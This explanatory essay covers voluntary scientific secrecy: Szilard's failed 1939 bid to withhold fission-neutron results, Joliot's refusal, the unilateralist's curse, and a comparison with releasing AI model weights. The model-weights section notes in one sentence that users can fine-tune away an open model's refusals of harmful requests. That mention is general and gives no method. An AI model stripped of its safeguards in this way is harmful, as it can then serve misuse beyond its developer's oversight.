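# Voluntary scientific secrecy and the single defector: fission, bird flu and AI model weights

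## What it means to withhold a result by agreement

Voluntary scientific secrecy is the practice of withholding a discovery from publication because the people who made it judge it dangerous, when no law compels them to. One person working alone can do this fairly easily, but when several people hold the same discovery, any one of them can end the secrecy by disclosing it. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to hold back their results on the splitting of uranium. Virologists faced a version of it in 2011 and 2012 over two papers on bird flu. The companies that train large AI models face it now, whenever they decide whether to let the public download one.

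Szilard wanted *collective withholding*, in which several parties have the same dangerous result, or could soon reach it, and each chooses not to publish it. A laboratory six months behind the leaders can still end the secret when it catches up, so a pact only among those who already have the result leaves out people whose silence it will need. The parties may share manuscripts with each other, and may even tell the public that they have found something, as long as they withhold the dangerous part.

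Governments keep secrets by classification, which rests on legal authority rather than agreement. Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), only the US President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power may classify new information, and only if the government owns or controls it or it was produced by or for the government. The order therefore doesn't cover an alarming result that a physicist finds in a private university's laboratory without government money, though a separate law governs nuclear weapons data. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and must set a date or event that ends the secret, in most cases within 25 years. Basic research with no clear relation to national security may not be classified. People who keep a secret by agreement have to settle among themselves who judges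 the danger and when the secret ends, and they have no sanction for anyone who talks.

Companies keep trade secrets for a different purpose, to make money. The United States Code, in its *Definitions* (2021), limits the term to information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy count as improper ways to acquire it, but independent derivation and reverse engineering do not. So a company has a remedy against an employee who takes its formula to a competitor, but none against a competitor who works out the same formula. A company with a trade secret hopes that its rivals never discover it, whereas in collective withholding the rivals have already made the discovery, or nearly, and the company needs them to keep quiet too.

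For centuries, scientists have also held back results for reasons unrelated to danger. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), writes that they worried about garbled reports and about rivals who might take a hint and get to the next result first. They withhold the result only until the paper is ready, and everyone expects it to be published. But Szilard had in mind papers that might go unpublished for as long as the danger lasted.

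In practice, commercial and safety motives mix. An AI company that keeps a model to itself protects its revenue and may also prevent misuse, so an observer cannot easily tell which motive led to the decision. It becomes clear only when one motive favors release and the other favors secrecy.

### Four ways for the secret to get out

Suppose three laboratories, in Leeds, Nairobi and Winnipeg, each find the same small mutation that lets a wheat fungus attack every resistant variety farmers now plant. They agree to publish nothing until breeders have a new variety ready.

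The Winnipeg laboratory keeps the agreement for five months, then publishes when its grant comes up for renewal. It is a *defector*, a party who agrees to withhold a result and then publishes it. Meanwhile the Leeds group hears that a fourth group, in Wageningen, has also found the mutation, and asks it to join the agreement. The head of the Wageningen group declines and publishes the sequence because he thinks breeders will work faster if they can all see it. He is a *refuser*, a party who declines a request to withhold a result and publishes it, and so breaks no promise.

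A doctoral student in São Paulo has never heard of any of this. She finds the mutation in her own samples and puts her paper online. That makes her an *outsider*, a party whom nobody asked, or who never knew of the agreement, and who publishes. Finally, the Nairobi laboratory gives the sequence in confidence to a breeder at a seed company, who needs it for his work. He decides that farmers have a right to know and sends it to a newspaper. He is a *leaker*, someone who received the result in confidence and makes it public. (A burglar who copies the laboratory's files belongs to none of these types. He has defeated the locks, and the agreement had nothing to do with him.)

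People speak of the "single defector" who ruins such an agreement. The phrase covers all four cases, but a measure that would have stopped one defector would have done nothing about another. The Winnipeg laboratory might have kept to the agreement if the other laboratories had vouched for its unpublished work to the funder, or if it had faced a penalty for breaking its word. Penalties for broken promises would not have worked at Wageningen, where somebody had to answer the man's argument or offer him terms he liked better than publishing. The student might have agreed at once, but nobody knew to ask her. To reach people like her, the laboratories need a point that all papers in the field pass through, such as a journal editor who knows of the agreement and can put a newcomer in touch with the others. Even that fails if she posts the paper herself. The laboratories could have guarded against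 the breeder only by telling fewer people or choosing them better.

Some cases are hard to classify as defection or refusal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of vaccine researchers who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He is a defector if he had first gone along with the majority, and a refuser if he had told his colleagues that their view did not bind him, which would have given them some warning and a chance to change his mind. Bostrom and colleagues do not need to settle which he is, since their argument depends on how many people are able to act alone, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone designing an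 agreement. Frédéric Joliot, the French physicist who turned down Szilard's request in 1939, was a refuser.

### Priority

Winnipeg published to save a grant, and grants depend in part on *priority*, the credit that goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman (2016) explain why priority matters to scientists with an analogy from the sociologist Robert Merton, who compared a discovery to personal property. A new result belongs to the scientist alone, but it does nothing for science or the scientist's reputation until the scientist gives it away to everyone. In exchange, the scientist expects acknowledgement, which leads to jobs and further grants.

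Journals confer priority because a journal article presents the data and method to other scientists in a permanent, well-known place, with a date. Before printing it, the editor sends it to other specialists for checking (peer review), which adds an early judgment that the work is sound. Vale and Hyman call the release of the result disclosure and the judging of it validation. Validation continues long after the article appears, as other people repeat the work, cite it and build on it. Disclosure can be slow too. In biology, a paper takes from a few weeks to more than two years to go from submission to print. When Vale and Hyman wrote, most journals kept no public record of the original submission, so its date could not serve as the date of disclosure. Preprint servers, websites that post papers before peer review, have cut this delay. According to *Ten simple rules to consider regarding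 preprint submission*, a paper usually appears within 24 hours, with a timestamp that nobody can edit.

Scientists who publish second can still get credit. Several groups have often shared the credit for one discovery although their papers appeared at different times, and Darwin's name stuck to natural selection more firmly than Wallace's because of the evidence he assembled in *On the Origin of Species*. But a scientist who withholds a result goes without the usual credit for it, and anyone who publishes it in the meantime may get that credit instead. The plan of 1939 partly addressed this problem. As Weart describes it, authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to certify who had found what and when, and the journals would delay the printing. This establishes the date of a result but does much less to validate it, since nobody outside the circle can repeat or cite a paper they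 have not seen. The lack of validation would matter most to a young physicist who had not yet built a reputation.

### What makes a chain reaction grow

The result Szilard wanted to withhold concerned neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nuclei of atoms. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two pieces of about equal mass, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and a few neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus and release more neutrons, in what is called a chain reaction.

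Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many of those neutrons cause another fission. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter in the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, lists the ways to lose one. It may escape from the uranium, a uranium nucleus may capture it without splitting, or an impurity may absorb it. If ν is the average number of neutrons that each fission frees, and *p* is the share of them that cause another fission, then one fission leads on average to *k* = ν × *p* fissions in the next generation and *k*ⁿ in the *n*th generation after it. If *k* is 2, the tenth generation has 1,024 fissions (Atomic Archive, *Nuclear Chain Reactions*). If *k* is 1.1, it has between two and three. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction dies out. According to *Explosive chain reaction*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the fissions in a bomb double 80 times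 in a millionth of a second, which is enough to split a kilogram of material and release as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT.

If ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, had been one or less, no arrangement of uranium, however pure or large, could have sustained a growing reaction. The true value, Weart notes, is about 2.5, so a reaction grows once more than 40 percent of the neutrons cause another fission.

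Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons*, estimated that each fission releases roughly two neutrons. At Columbia University, they exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and used a helium-filled detector to count the fast neutrons that came out. They saw about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when a sheet of cadmium kept the slow neutrons away from the uranium, so they attributed the other 45 or so to fission. To get the number of neutrons per fission, they estimated that about 800,000 fissions a minute were taking place in the oxide and allowed for the detector's size and the neutrons it would miss. A physicist in another country could have learned from the two-page paper that a bomb might be worth attempting, though nobody could have built one from it.

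### Model weights

*Model weights* are numbers too, but a large AI model has billions of them, and together they are the working system itself. A developer sets their values by training the model on a great many examples. The weights then determine what the model produces from a given input, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

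A developer can sell the use of a model without handing over its weights. Customers type into an app or a website, or their own software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's computers send back the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outside user can use, through apps and APIs, to models that anyone may download complete with code and training data. As long as the developer sells only access, it can monitor use, cut off a customer and repair a fault for everyone at once.

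The developer of an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download, gives up all of that. Users can remove the model's refusals of harmful requests by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), which costs far less than training a new model. They can then run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. NTIA also describes a middle option in which only vetted researchers get the weights. Fewer people then have the file, though any of them could leak it.

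A developer who regrets a release cannot undo it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. A printed paper is just as hard to recall, but readers of the neutron paper still had years of research and construction ahead of them, while someone who downloads a dangerous model has the finished product.

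In another respect, model weights are easier to keep secret than a finding about fission. Laboratories in New York and Paris could find the same neutrons because uranium behaves the same way in both cities, but no company will independently arrive at another's exact weights. For models, reproducing a result means reaching the same capability, which a rival does by training its own model. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

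## How the 1939 fission agreement was built and how it collapsed

### The secret patent and the first proposal

Szilard began asking for secrecy several years before the discovery of fission. In September 1933, some months after he fled Germany for England, it occurred to him that an element that released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed might sustain a chain reaction and make an atomic bomb possible. According to the US Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, he was then a relative unknown among nuclear physicists and found little support for a research project. No one could name an element that behaved this way, but he applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934.

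Patents are usually public, but British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, and Szilard asked for this. Weart writes that Szilard warned the government that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The Admiralty then requested the secrecy. The Ministry of Supply (1949) reminded him of this fifteen years later, when it offered to lift the restrictions.

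What Szilard hoped to gain is less clear. Weart treats the patent as an attempt to control how others used Szilard's work. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, offers a different explanation in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014). He says that security officials and technical experts had to see a secret military patent, and that Szilard hoped some of them would be interested enough to pay for experiments. In this account, Szilard did not expect the patent to stop German scientists. Either way, its secrecy did not bind anyone else who had the same idea, so he needed other physicists to cooperate.

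In 1935, Leo Szilard told one professor that his own ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first. In a letter that year to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he proposed that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with people working on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected a poor reception, because many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action."

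The leading British physicists were unreceptive to Szilard. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They suspected he was taking out patents to make money. They also disliked secrecy itself because they thought science without open criticism would go wrong as well as slow down.

Lindemann remembered the proposal differently when General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, asked him about Szilard ten years later. In *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), Lindemann recalls that Szilard wanted scientists to agree not to help with any lethal use of chain reactions. A scientist could keep that promise and still publish everything. Szilard may have made both proposals, but his own 1935 letter is about who gets to read the results, and he took up that idea again in 1939.

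By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction. He had suspected that neutrons could split indium, but after two weeks of tests he concluded that they did not. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* and the editors' notes to them. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January, and on the 26th he cabled the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

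### A letter that asked for nothing yet

Szilard now wanted to find out whether fission released neutrons, and to keep the answer from Germany. In a draft chapter of his memoirs, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he describes a plan to contact the laboratories in America, England and France where somebody might think of the experiment and be able to perform it. If they found neutrons, the three countries would keep the fact to themselves. He most wanted to reach Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who had just fled Fascist Italy.

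Szilard missed his first chance to talk to Fermi because he spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By then Fermi had thought of the chain reaction himself and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi to keep the matter quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *The Intellectual Migration* includes Szilard's observation that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would.

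Szilard already had a contact in Paris, Joliot (1937), who had offered him the use of a high-voltage tube there for an experiment. Szilard recalled that late in January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram in which Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban told a visiting physicist that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission and had decided to keep quiet. Joliot was working on fission, but Weart doubts that the telegram concerned that work, because the visitor had left Paris before Joliot began it.

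On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. A few physicists in New York were asking whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and so perhaps for bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments." They had discussed whether to keep such results out of the journals and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not reached a conclusion, but Szilard would cable if they did. Fermi was doing the experiments, and Szilard would be glad to hear of any earlier result from Paris. Szilard added that if Joliot thought physicists should hold something back, his colleagues in America would take his opinion very seriously.

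So Joliot learned that a request might come, but he did not receive one. Szilard later remembered the letter as stronger than it was, attributing to it two statements it does not contain. In a note on the affair, he wrote that it suggested Joliot "collaborate with us in keeping any positive results secret." In his reminiscences, he recalled telling Joliot that there should be no publication if fission released neutrons.

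Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did. He said he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked Joliot to help another Italian refugee scientist. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot could reasonably conclude that Szilard was speaking only for himself, and that Fermi, the most important physicist at Columbia, would publish as soon as he had results.

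Joliot and his collaborators Halban and Lew Kowarski did not answer Szilard. They waited some weeks for the cable, and when it didn't come, they supposed that the Americans had abandoned the idea. Kowarski later testified that they then "simply published."

### Papers held back in New York

The French team had two experiments under way. Both had to detect the few neutrons that fission releases among the many needed to cause it. Halban's experiment counted neutrons and looked for extra ones when uranium was present. Kowarski's, like the one Szilard and Zinn did at Columbia, started the fissions with slow neutrons and looked for fast ones. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (1964), Kowarski puts the first result about eight days before Fermi's and the second about eight days after it. Both the French and Fermi believed that scientists everywhere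 were hard at work on the question, but Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment. An agreement between those two laboratories early in the year might therefore have been enough to keep the result out of print for a while.

Szilard, a guest at Columbia, had borrowed 2,000 dollars from a friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons. Fermi's group borrowed their neutron source and also saw the neutrons, in a differently designed experiment. On 15 March, as the physicists were finishing two papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day.

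Szilard recalled that the papers went to the journal with a request to hold them briefly, until a decision had been made about secrecy. A few days later, he and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi in Washington and argued for withholding them altogether. Fermi disliked the idea because he considered publication basic to scientific morality. But after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy, and that he would go along if the majority was against publication. The vote was two to one against, and Fermi agreed to have the papers delayed indefinitely.

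The American physicists also tried to interest their government. Soon after the experiments, Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton and a friend of Szilard's, told his colleagues that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone, and he arranged for Fermi to speak to a Navy committee. Fermi described the possibilities cautiously. Afterwards, one of the Navy's advisers telephoned a physicist in Washington to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Nothing came of the meeting, and Szilard and his friends went on without official backing.

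The agreement between Szilard, Teller and Fermi lasted a few days at most. By Szilard's account, they were still in Washington when they learned that Joliot's team had reported in the British journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Weart dates the note to 16 March and the editors of Szilard's reminiscences to 18 March. Either way, the French had sent it off before Fermi joined the agreement. Fermi now argued that there was no secret left to keep.

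Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the crucial figure, the average number of neutrons released per fission, and that Columbia could bargain with its silence. If the Americans stopped publishing and the French continued, the Americans would know both sets of results and Joliot only his own, so he would have to agree to stop too. This would have worked only if Joliot needed the American results, but his team was already working out the number itself. It sent *Nature* an estimate on 7 April, three weeks after the Columbia papers went to the *Physical Review*.

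Fermi was not convinced, but he wanted to be fair. He and Szilard agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

### The telegram of 31 March

While Pegram was thinking it over, Szilard and his friends kept recruiting. One of them, the Austrian refugee Victor Weisskopf, later said they knew the attempt was hopeless but thought they had to try. Weisskopf was a close friend of Halban's, so he and Szilard drafted a long telegram to Halban and Weisskopf signed it. They sent it on 31 March, eight weeks after the letter that had promised a cable.

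In the telegram, Weisskopf asked Halban to tell Joliot that several physicists had sent papers on the subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared, and had agreed to delay them for the reasons in Szilard's letter. He also wanted to know whether Joliot would delay his own. He then proposed that the journals receive papers as usual but not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, physicists would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

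This was Szilard's 1935 proposal with protection for priority added. The telegram did not name anyone to decide when the danger had passed, and it had no rule for a paper whose author wanted it printed at once.

On the same day, Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading physicist in Manchester, to ask whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings* of the Royal Society would help. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge to ask him to support Blackett. He said the matter was rather urgent because American scientists were willing to cooperate but might lose out if they kept quiet while others published. The American offer therefore depended from the start on others also withholding their results.

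Weart's account and the surviving cables allow a fairly complete list of who had joined by the first week of April.

| Person or journal | Position in early April 1939 |
|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi, Columbia | Agreed to follow the majority, then wanted to publish once the French note appeared |
| Richard Roberts and Merle Tuve, Carnegie Institution, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Promised to support the plan |
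| *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* | Expected to cooperate |
| Niels Bohr, Copenhagen, then visiting the United States | Agreed to go along, with doubts |
| Maurice Goldhaber, University of Illinois | Included in the plan and promised secrecy |
| Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley | Probably heard of the plan on 3 April |
| John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review* | Took part |

Tate was especially useful for reaching newcomers, since he saw nearly every important American physics paper. Bohr's support was more hesitant. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts. Still, he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject until it had cabled him the results and received an answer. Apparently he did not post it right away.

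Szilard's group had put most of this together in a couple of weeks, with no money and no official standing. The main thing they still lacked was an answer from Paris.

### The French answer

A reply signed by Joliot, Halban and Kowarski came around 5 April. They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They found the proposal of 31 March very reasonable but too late. A week earlier they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

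This was a misunderstanding. Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution had seen delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a uranium nucleus give off in the seconds after it splits. There are too few of these to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and the Science Service writer had noted in February that they might not be enough. But on 16 March the agency put out a second release, about the French note, which said the French result confirmed what the Carnegie group had already announced. Weart thinks it very likely that Joliot's team saw this release. If so, they read that they had come second with a discovery nobody else had published, and that the Americans who wanted silence had been talking to the newspapers.

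Weisskopf was away, so Szilard answered at once. He explained that Roberts's paper was harmless and that the Carnegie group had now promised to cooperate. The Americans had so far held back their papers, and Szilard asked whether Joliot would delay his too or thought they should now publish everything. Joliot replied in one line that he had studied the question and was for publishing now. The sources differ slightly on the dates. The copy of the cable in Szilard's files is dated 5 April, but Weart says Szilard answered the day after the French cable, and at one point puts the final exchange on 7 April.

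Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, that Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had published one letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. The French cable does refer to Roberts's work, but Szilard corrected the mistake within a day or so, and Joliot still chose to publish. The press report probably made the refusal easier, but it cannot have been the whole reason.

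Joliot explained himself to Szilard in a letter dated 19 April. He wrote that the question of delay had embarrassed him because he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. His only reasons, he said, were that others besides his team and the people Szilard had contacted were working on the subject, and that newspapers and scientific journals, in France and abroad, were already explaining what fission might mean for energy. He supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

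Szilard could not have met that condition, because the laboratories likely to take up the question included German ones, and his plan was meant to exclude them. A physicist in Berlin who measured the neutrons independently would have been free to publish, and the French would have delayed their own results without keeping the finding secret.

The French physicists later recalled more reasons for the decision than Joliot had given in his letter, and Weart collected them. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy on principle. The team also thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have used many tons of ordinary uranium. They expected industrial power from uranium much sooner, so they thought of fission as a new industry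 as much as a weapon.

The French also doubted that others would keep to the agreement. No one had tried such a pact before, and as far as they knew, the only people behind it were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard had no regular post or salary there. On 6 April, in the same week as the French cables, Pegram wrote to confirm that Szilard was a guest of the department until 1 June. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi had written to them in February but had not mentioned it. Bohr had agreed to go along with the plan, and Blackett and Cockcroft had promised support, but the telegram to Halban did not mention Bohr and mentioned Blackett only as someone the Americans were contacting.

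If others published, the French could lose credit for the discovery, and Joliot had particular reason to fear this. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview* (2018), Weart recounts how Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had found evidence of the neutron and then the positron, but both times someone else explained it and got the credit. When they discovered artificial radioactivity, which won them a Nobel Prize, Joliot danced around the room because this time they were not too late.

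Joliot's team also worried about money. French laboratories had struggled for funds through the Depression, and although Joliot had more than most by 1939, the team feared that without priority they would have trouble paying for work on nuclear power. Kowarski recalled that Joliot went to Brussels to see Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, and that they reached initial agreements about future industrial work. The team also applied for patents.

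Finally, the French thought the plan would fail even if every laboratory on the list kept its word. They expected manuscripts passing among four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union sooner or later, and they thought scientists there surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. Fermi and Bohr had made much the same objection.

It is hard to say how much each reason counted. Joliot's letter is the only explanation from the time, but he was writing to a man he had just disappointed, and he had no cause to bring up credit or funding. The longer list rests partly on Kowarski's 1967 testimony to an American patent compensation board and on other recollections from long afterwards. The one reason common to both is that Joliot did not believe the agreement covered enough people. Szilard might have eased that doubt by telling the French about the British support or asking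 Bohr to write to them. He could do much less about Joliot's hopes for a nuclear industry or his dislike of secrecy.

### Pegram's decision

Pegram still had to decide what Columbia would do. Szilard's arguments had some force, but others in the department argued that trying to restrict publication was futile and a breach of scientific custom. Rabi warned Szilard that he was the only one in the Columbia group who wanted to withhold the papers, and that if he persisted, his position there would become difficult and eventually impossible.

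After the French refusal, Pegram decided that Columbia should publish. Szilard later learned at least part of the reason, which he recounts in *The Intellectual Migration*. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew all about the Columbia research, and concluded that there was no point in keeping the results secret because they had already spread that far. But Goldhaber knew because Szilard had been writing to him about the work. Goldhaber had promised not to talk, and had discussed it with Rabi only because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group.

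Szilard is the only source for this story, and he heard it from Pegram, who was reporting what Rabi had found. Weart instead emphasizes the French reply and the earlier French note, which he says doomed the plan. In his account, Pegram gave up on secrecy without knowing how much progress Szilard and his friends had made elsewhere. The two accounts are largely compatible, and in both Pegram was badly informed about who had joined. Szilard had recruited people by letter and word of mouth, and Pegram seems to have had no list showing that Goldhaber had joined or that Blackett and the Carnegie group supported the agreement.

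Better information might not have changed the result. In a cable to Joliot, Szilard himself linked the decision to the French answer, saying that Columbia had received Joliot's message and would publish the papers it had sent to the *Physical Review*. They appeared in the 15 April issue. A week later *Nature* printed the second French paper, which gave an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission and helped to start official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

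### Defector or refuser

Joliot never made an agreement to withhold results, though short accounts tend to cast him as the one who broke it. When his team sent its first note to *Nature*, nobody had yet asked him to withhold anything. He had only a letter of 2 February, in which Szilard told him that a request might follow. For that note he was closest to an outsider, though an unusual one, because he knew that some physicists in New York were thinking about secrecy and why.

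Joliot published the second French paper, however, after refusing Szilard's request. By 7 April he had received a clear request, a description of the scheme and a correction of the mistake about Roberts, and he told Szilard that he declined. To get a different answer, Szilard would have needed to reach him earlier, with a definite request and better-known names behind it.

Only the Columbia group came close to defecting. Its members told colleagues in France and Britain that they were holding back their papers, then released them two weeks later. But the arrangement had never fully come into force, and the group gave notice before withdrawing. Wigner had told Dirac that American scientists would suffer if others published and they did not, and Szilard had asked Joliot whether they should all publish before the group released its own papers.

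Szilard does not seem to have thought Joliot had betrayed him. On 5 July he wrote to thank Joliot for his letter and said he very much regretted that physicists had not managed to arrange "a universally accepted policy" on publication. As far as he could see, nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions. He added that if they came up, it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of papers and set up "a sort of second line of defense," and that he might write again about this.

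## Why one refusal can be enough

Szilard needed every laboratory that could detect the neutrons released by fission to withhold its results, because any one of them could reveal the finding by publishing. Such an agreement can fail even if nobody in it is careless or selfish, because people who weigh the same danger honestly still reach different conclusions.

### The most optimistic judge decides

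Suppose *n* parties hold a dangerous result, and each decides independently whether to publish it. If each publishes with probability *p*, they all keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the secret gets out with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 percent, the risk of the secret getting out is about 23 percent with five parties and 64 percent with 20, even though each member of the larger group is no more likely to publish. To bring that risk down to 5 percent, each of the 20 would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about one in 400.

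Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins and so tends to overpay. In their model, publication has a true value for the common good, which is negative if the world would be better off without it. Each party estimates that value with some random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the harm is about as large as a typical mistake in judging it, and a single party would wrongly publish about 16 percent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. The average of the 20 estimates would almost always be negative, but the result is published if even one estimate is above zero.

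Plainly harmful results are less likely to be published. If the true value is two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes falls to 37 percent. The curse is worst when the harm is real but a sensible person could miss it, as with the neutron results of 1939.

The number *n* includes everyone able to publish, whether or not they have joined the agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Because the staff were outsiders, no promise among the four governments could have bound them.

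The same arithmetic works in reverse when everyone has to consent. If a paper needs the signatures of all 20 of its authors, the most pessimistic one decides, and good papers go unpublished.

### Remedies and objections

The parties could try to settle the matter by talking before anyone acts, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that they may not know who the others are, and that sharing the details may itself be the disclosure in dispute. People also go on disagreeing after they have heard all the same facts. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the way science rewards scientists also discourages them from seeking early advice.

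A party that cannot consult the others can still correct its own estimate by asking how good publication is likely to be if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of possible results vary as much as the errors in estimating them. A party on its own should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. If two parties could publish, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, at least one standard deviation.

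The third remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. More practically, the parties could follow existing laws and customs or take a majority vote. If they cannot meet, each could imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result. Fermi followed this remedy in Washington when he went along with the vote after losing two to one.

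It is less clear who should vote. A vote among only those able to publish tilts the result toward publication, because it excludes people who thought the research was a bad idea and never started it. Someone who plans to publish regardless of the result would also gain influence over what the others do without giving anything up. Bostrom and colleagues leave both problems open.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that fully rational parties would not simply follow their own judgment. Suppose there are five parties, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each party's impression is right 75 percent of the time. A party with a favorable impression can reason that its choice matters only if the other four keep quiet. If they are all following their impressions, their silence means that all four impressions are unfavorable. The chance that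 publication is good is then only one in 28, so the fifth party should keep quiet too.

But the other four can reason in the same way. If they would keep quiet whatever they thought, their silence is no evidence about the result, and the first party has only its own impression to go on. The post's solution is for a party with a favorable impression to publish only some of the time, about 15 percent when there are 15 parties. By the post's formulas, a harmful result is then published 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone follows their impression, while a good result stays unpublished 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so even perfect reasoners do much better if they can vote.

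*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. On the whole, participants acted too often. They often acted when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might have known more. They were more restrained when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high, because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. This restraint depends on people knowing how few they are, but in 1939 both Fermi and the French thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the neutrons.

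Sometimes the person who acts alone is right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of punishment. Bostrom and colleagues caution that history may remember the successes better than the failures, but accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall if past societies were too deferential for other reasons. Hornbein makes an exception for weapons technology, where he thinks everyone already understands the harm. But in 1939 the physicists disagreed about whether they were dealing with weapons technology.

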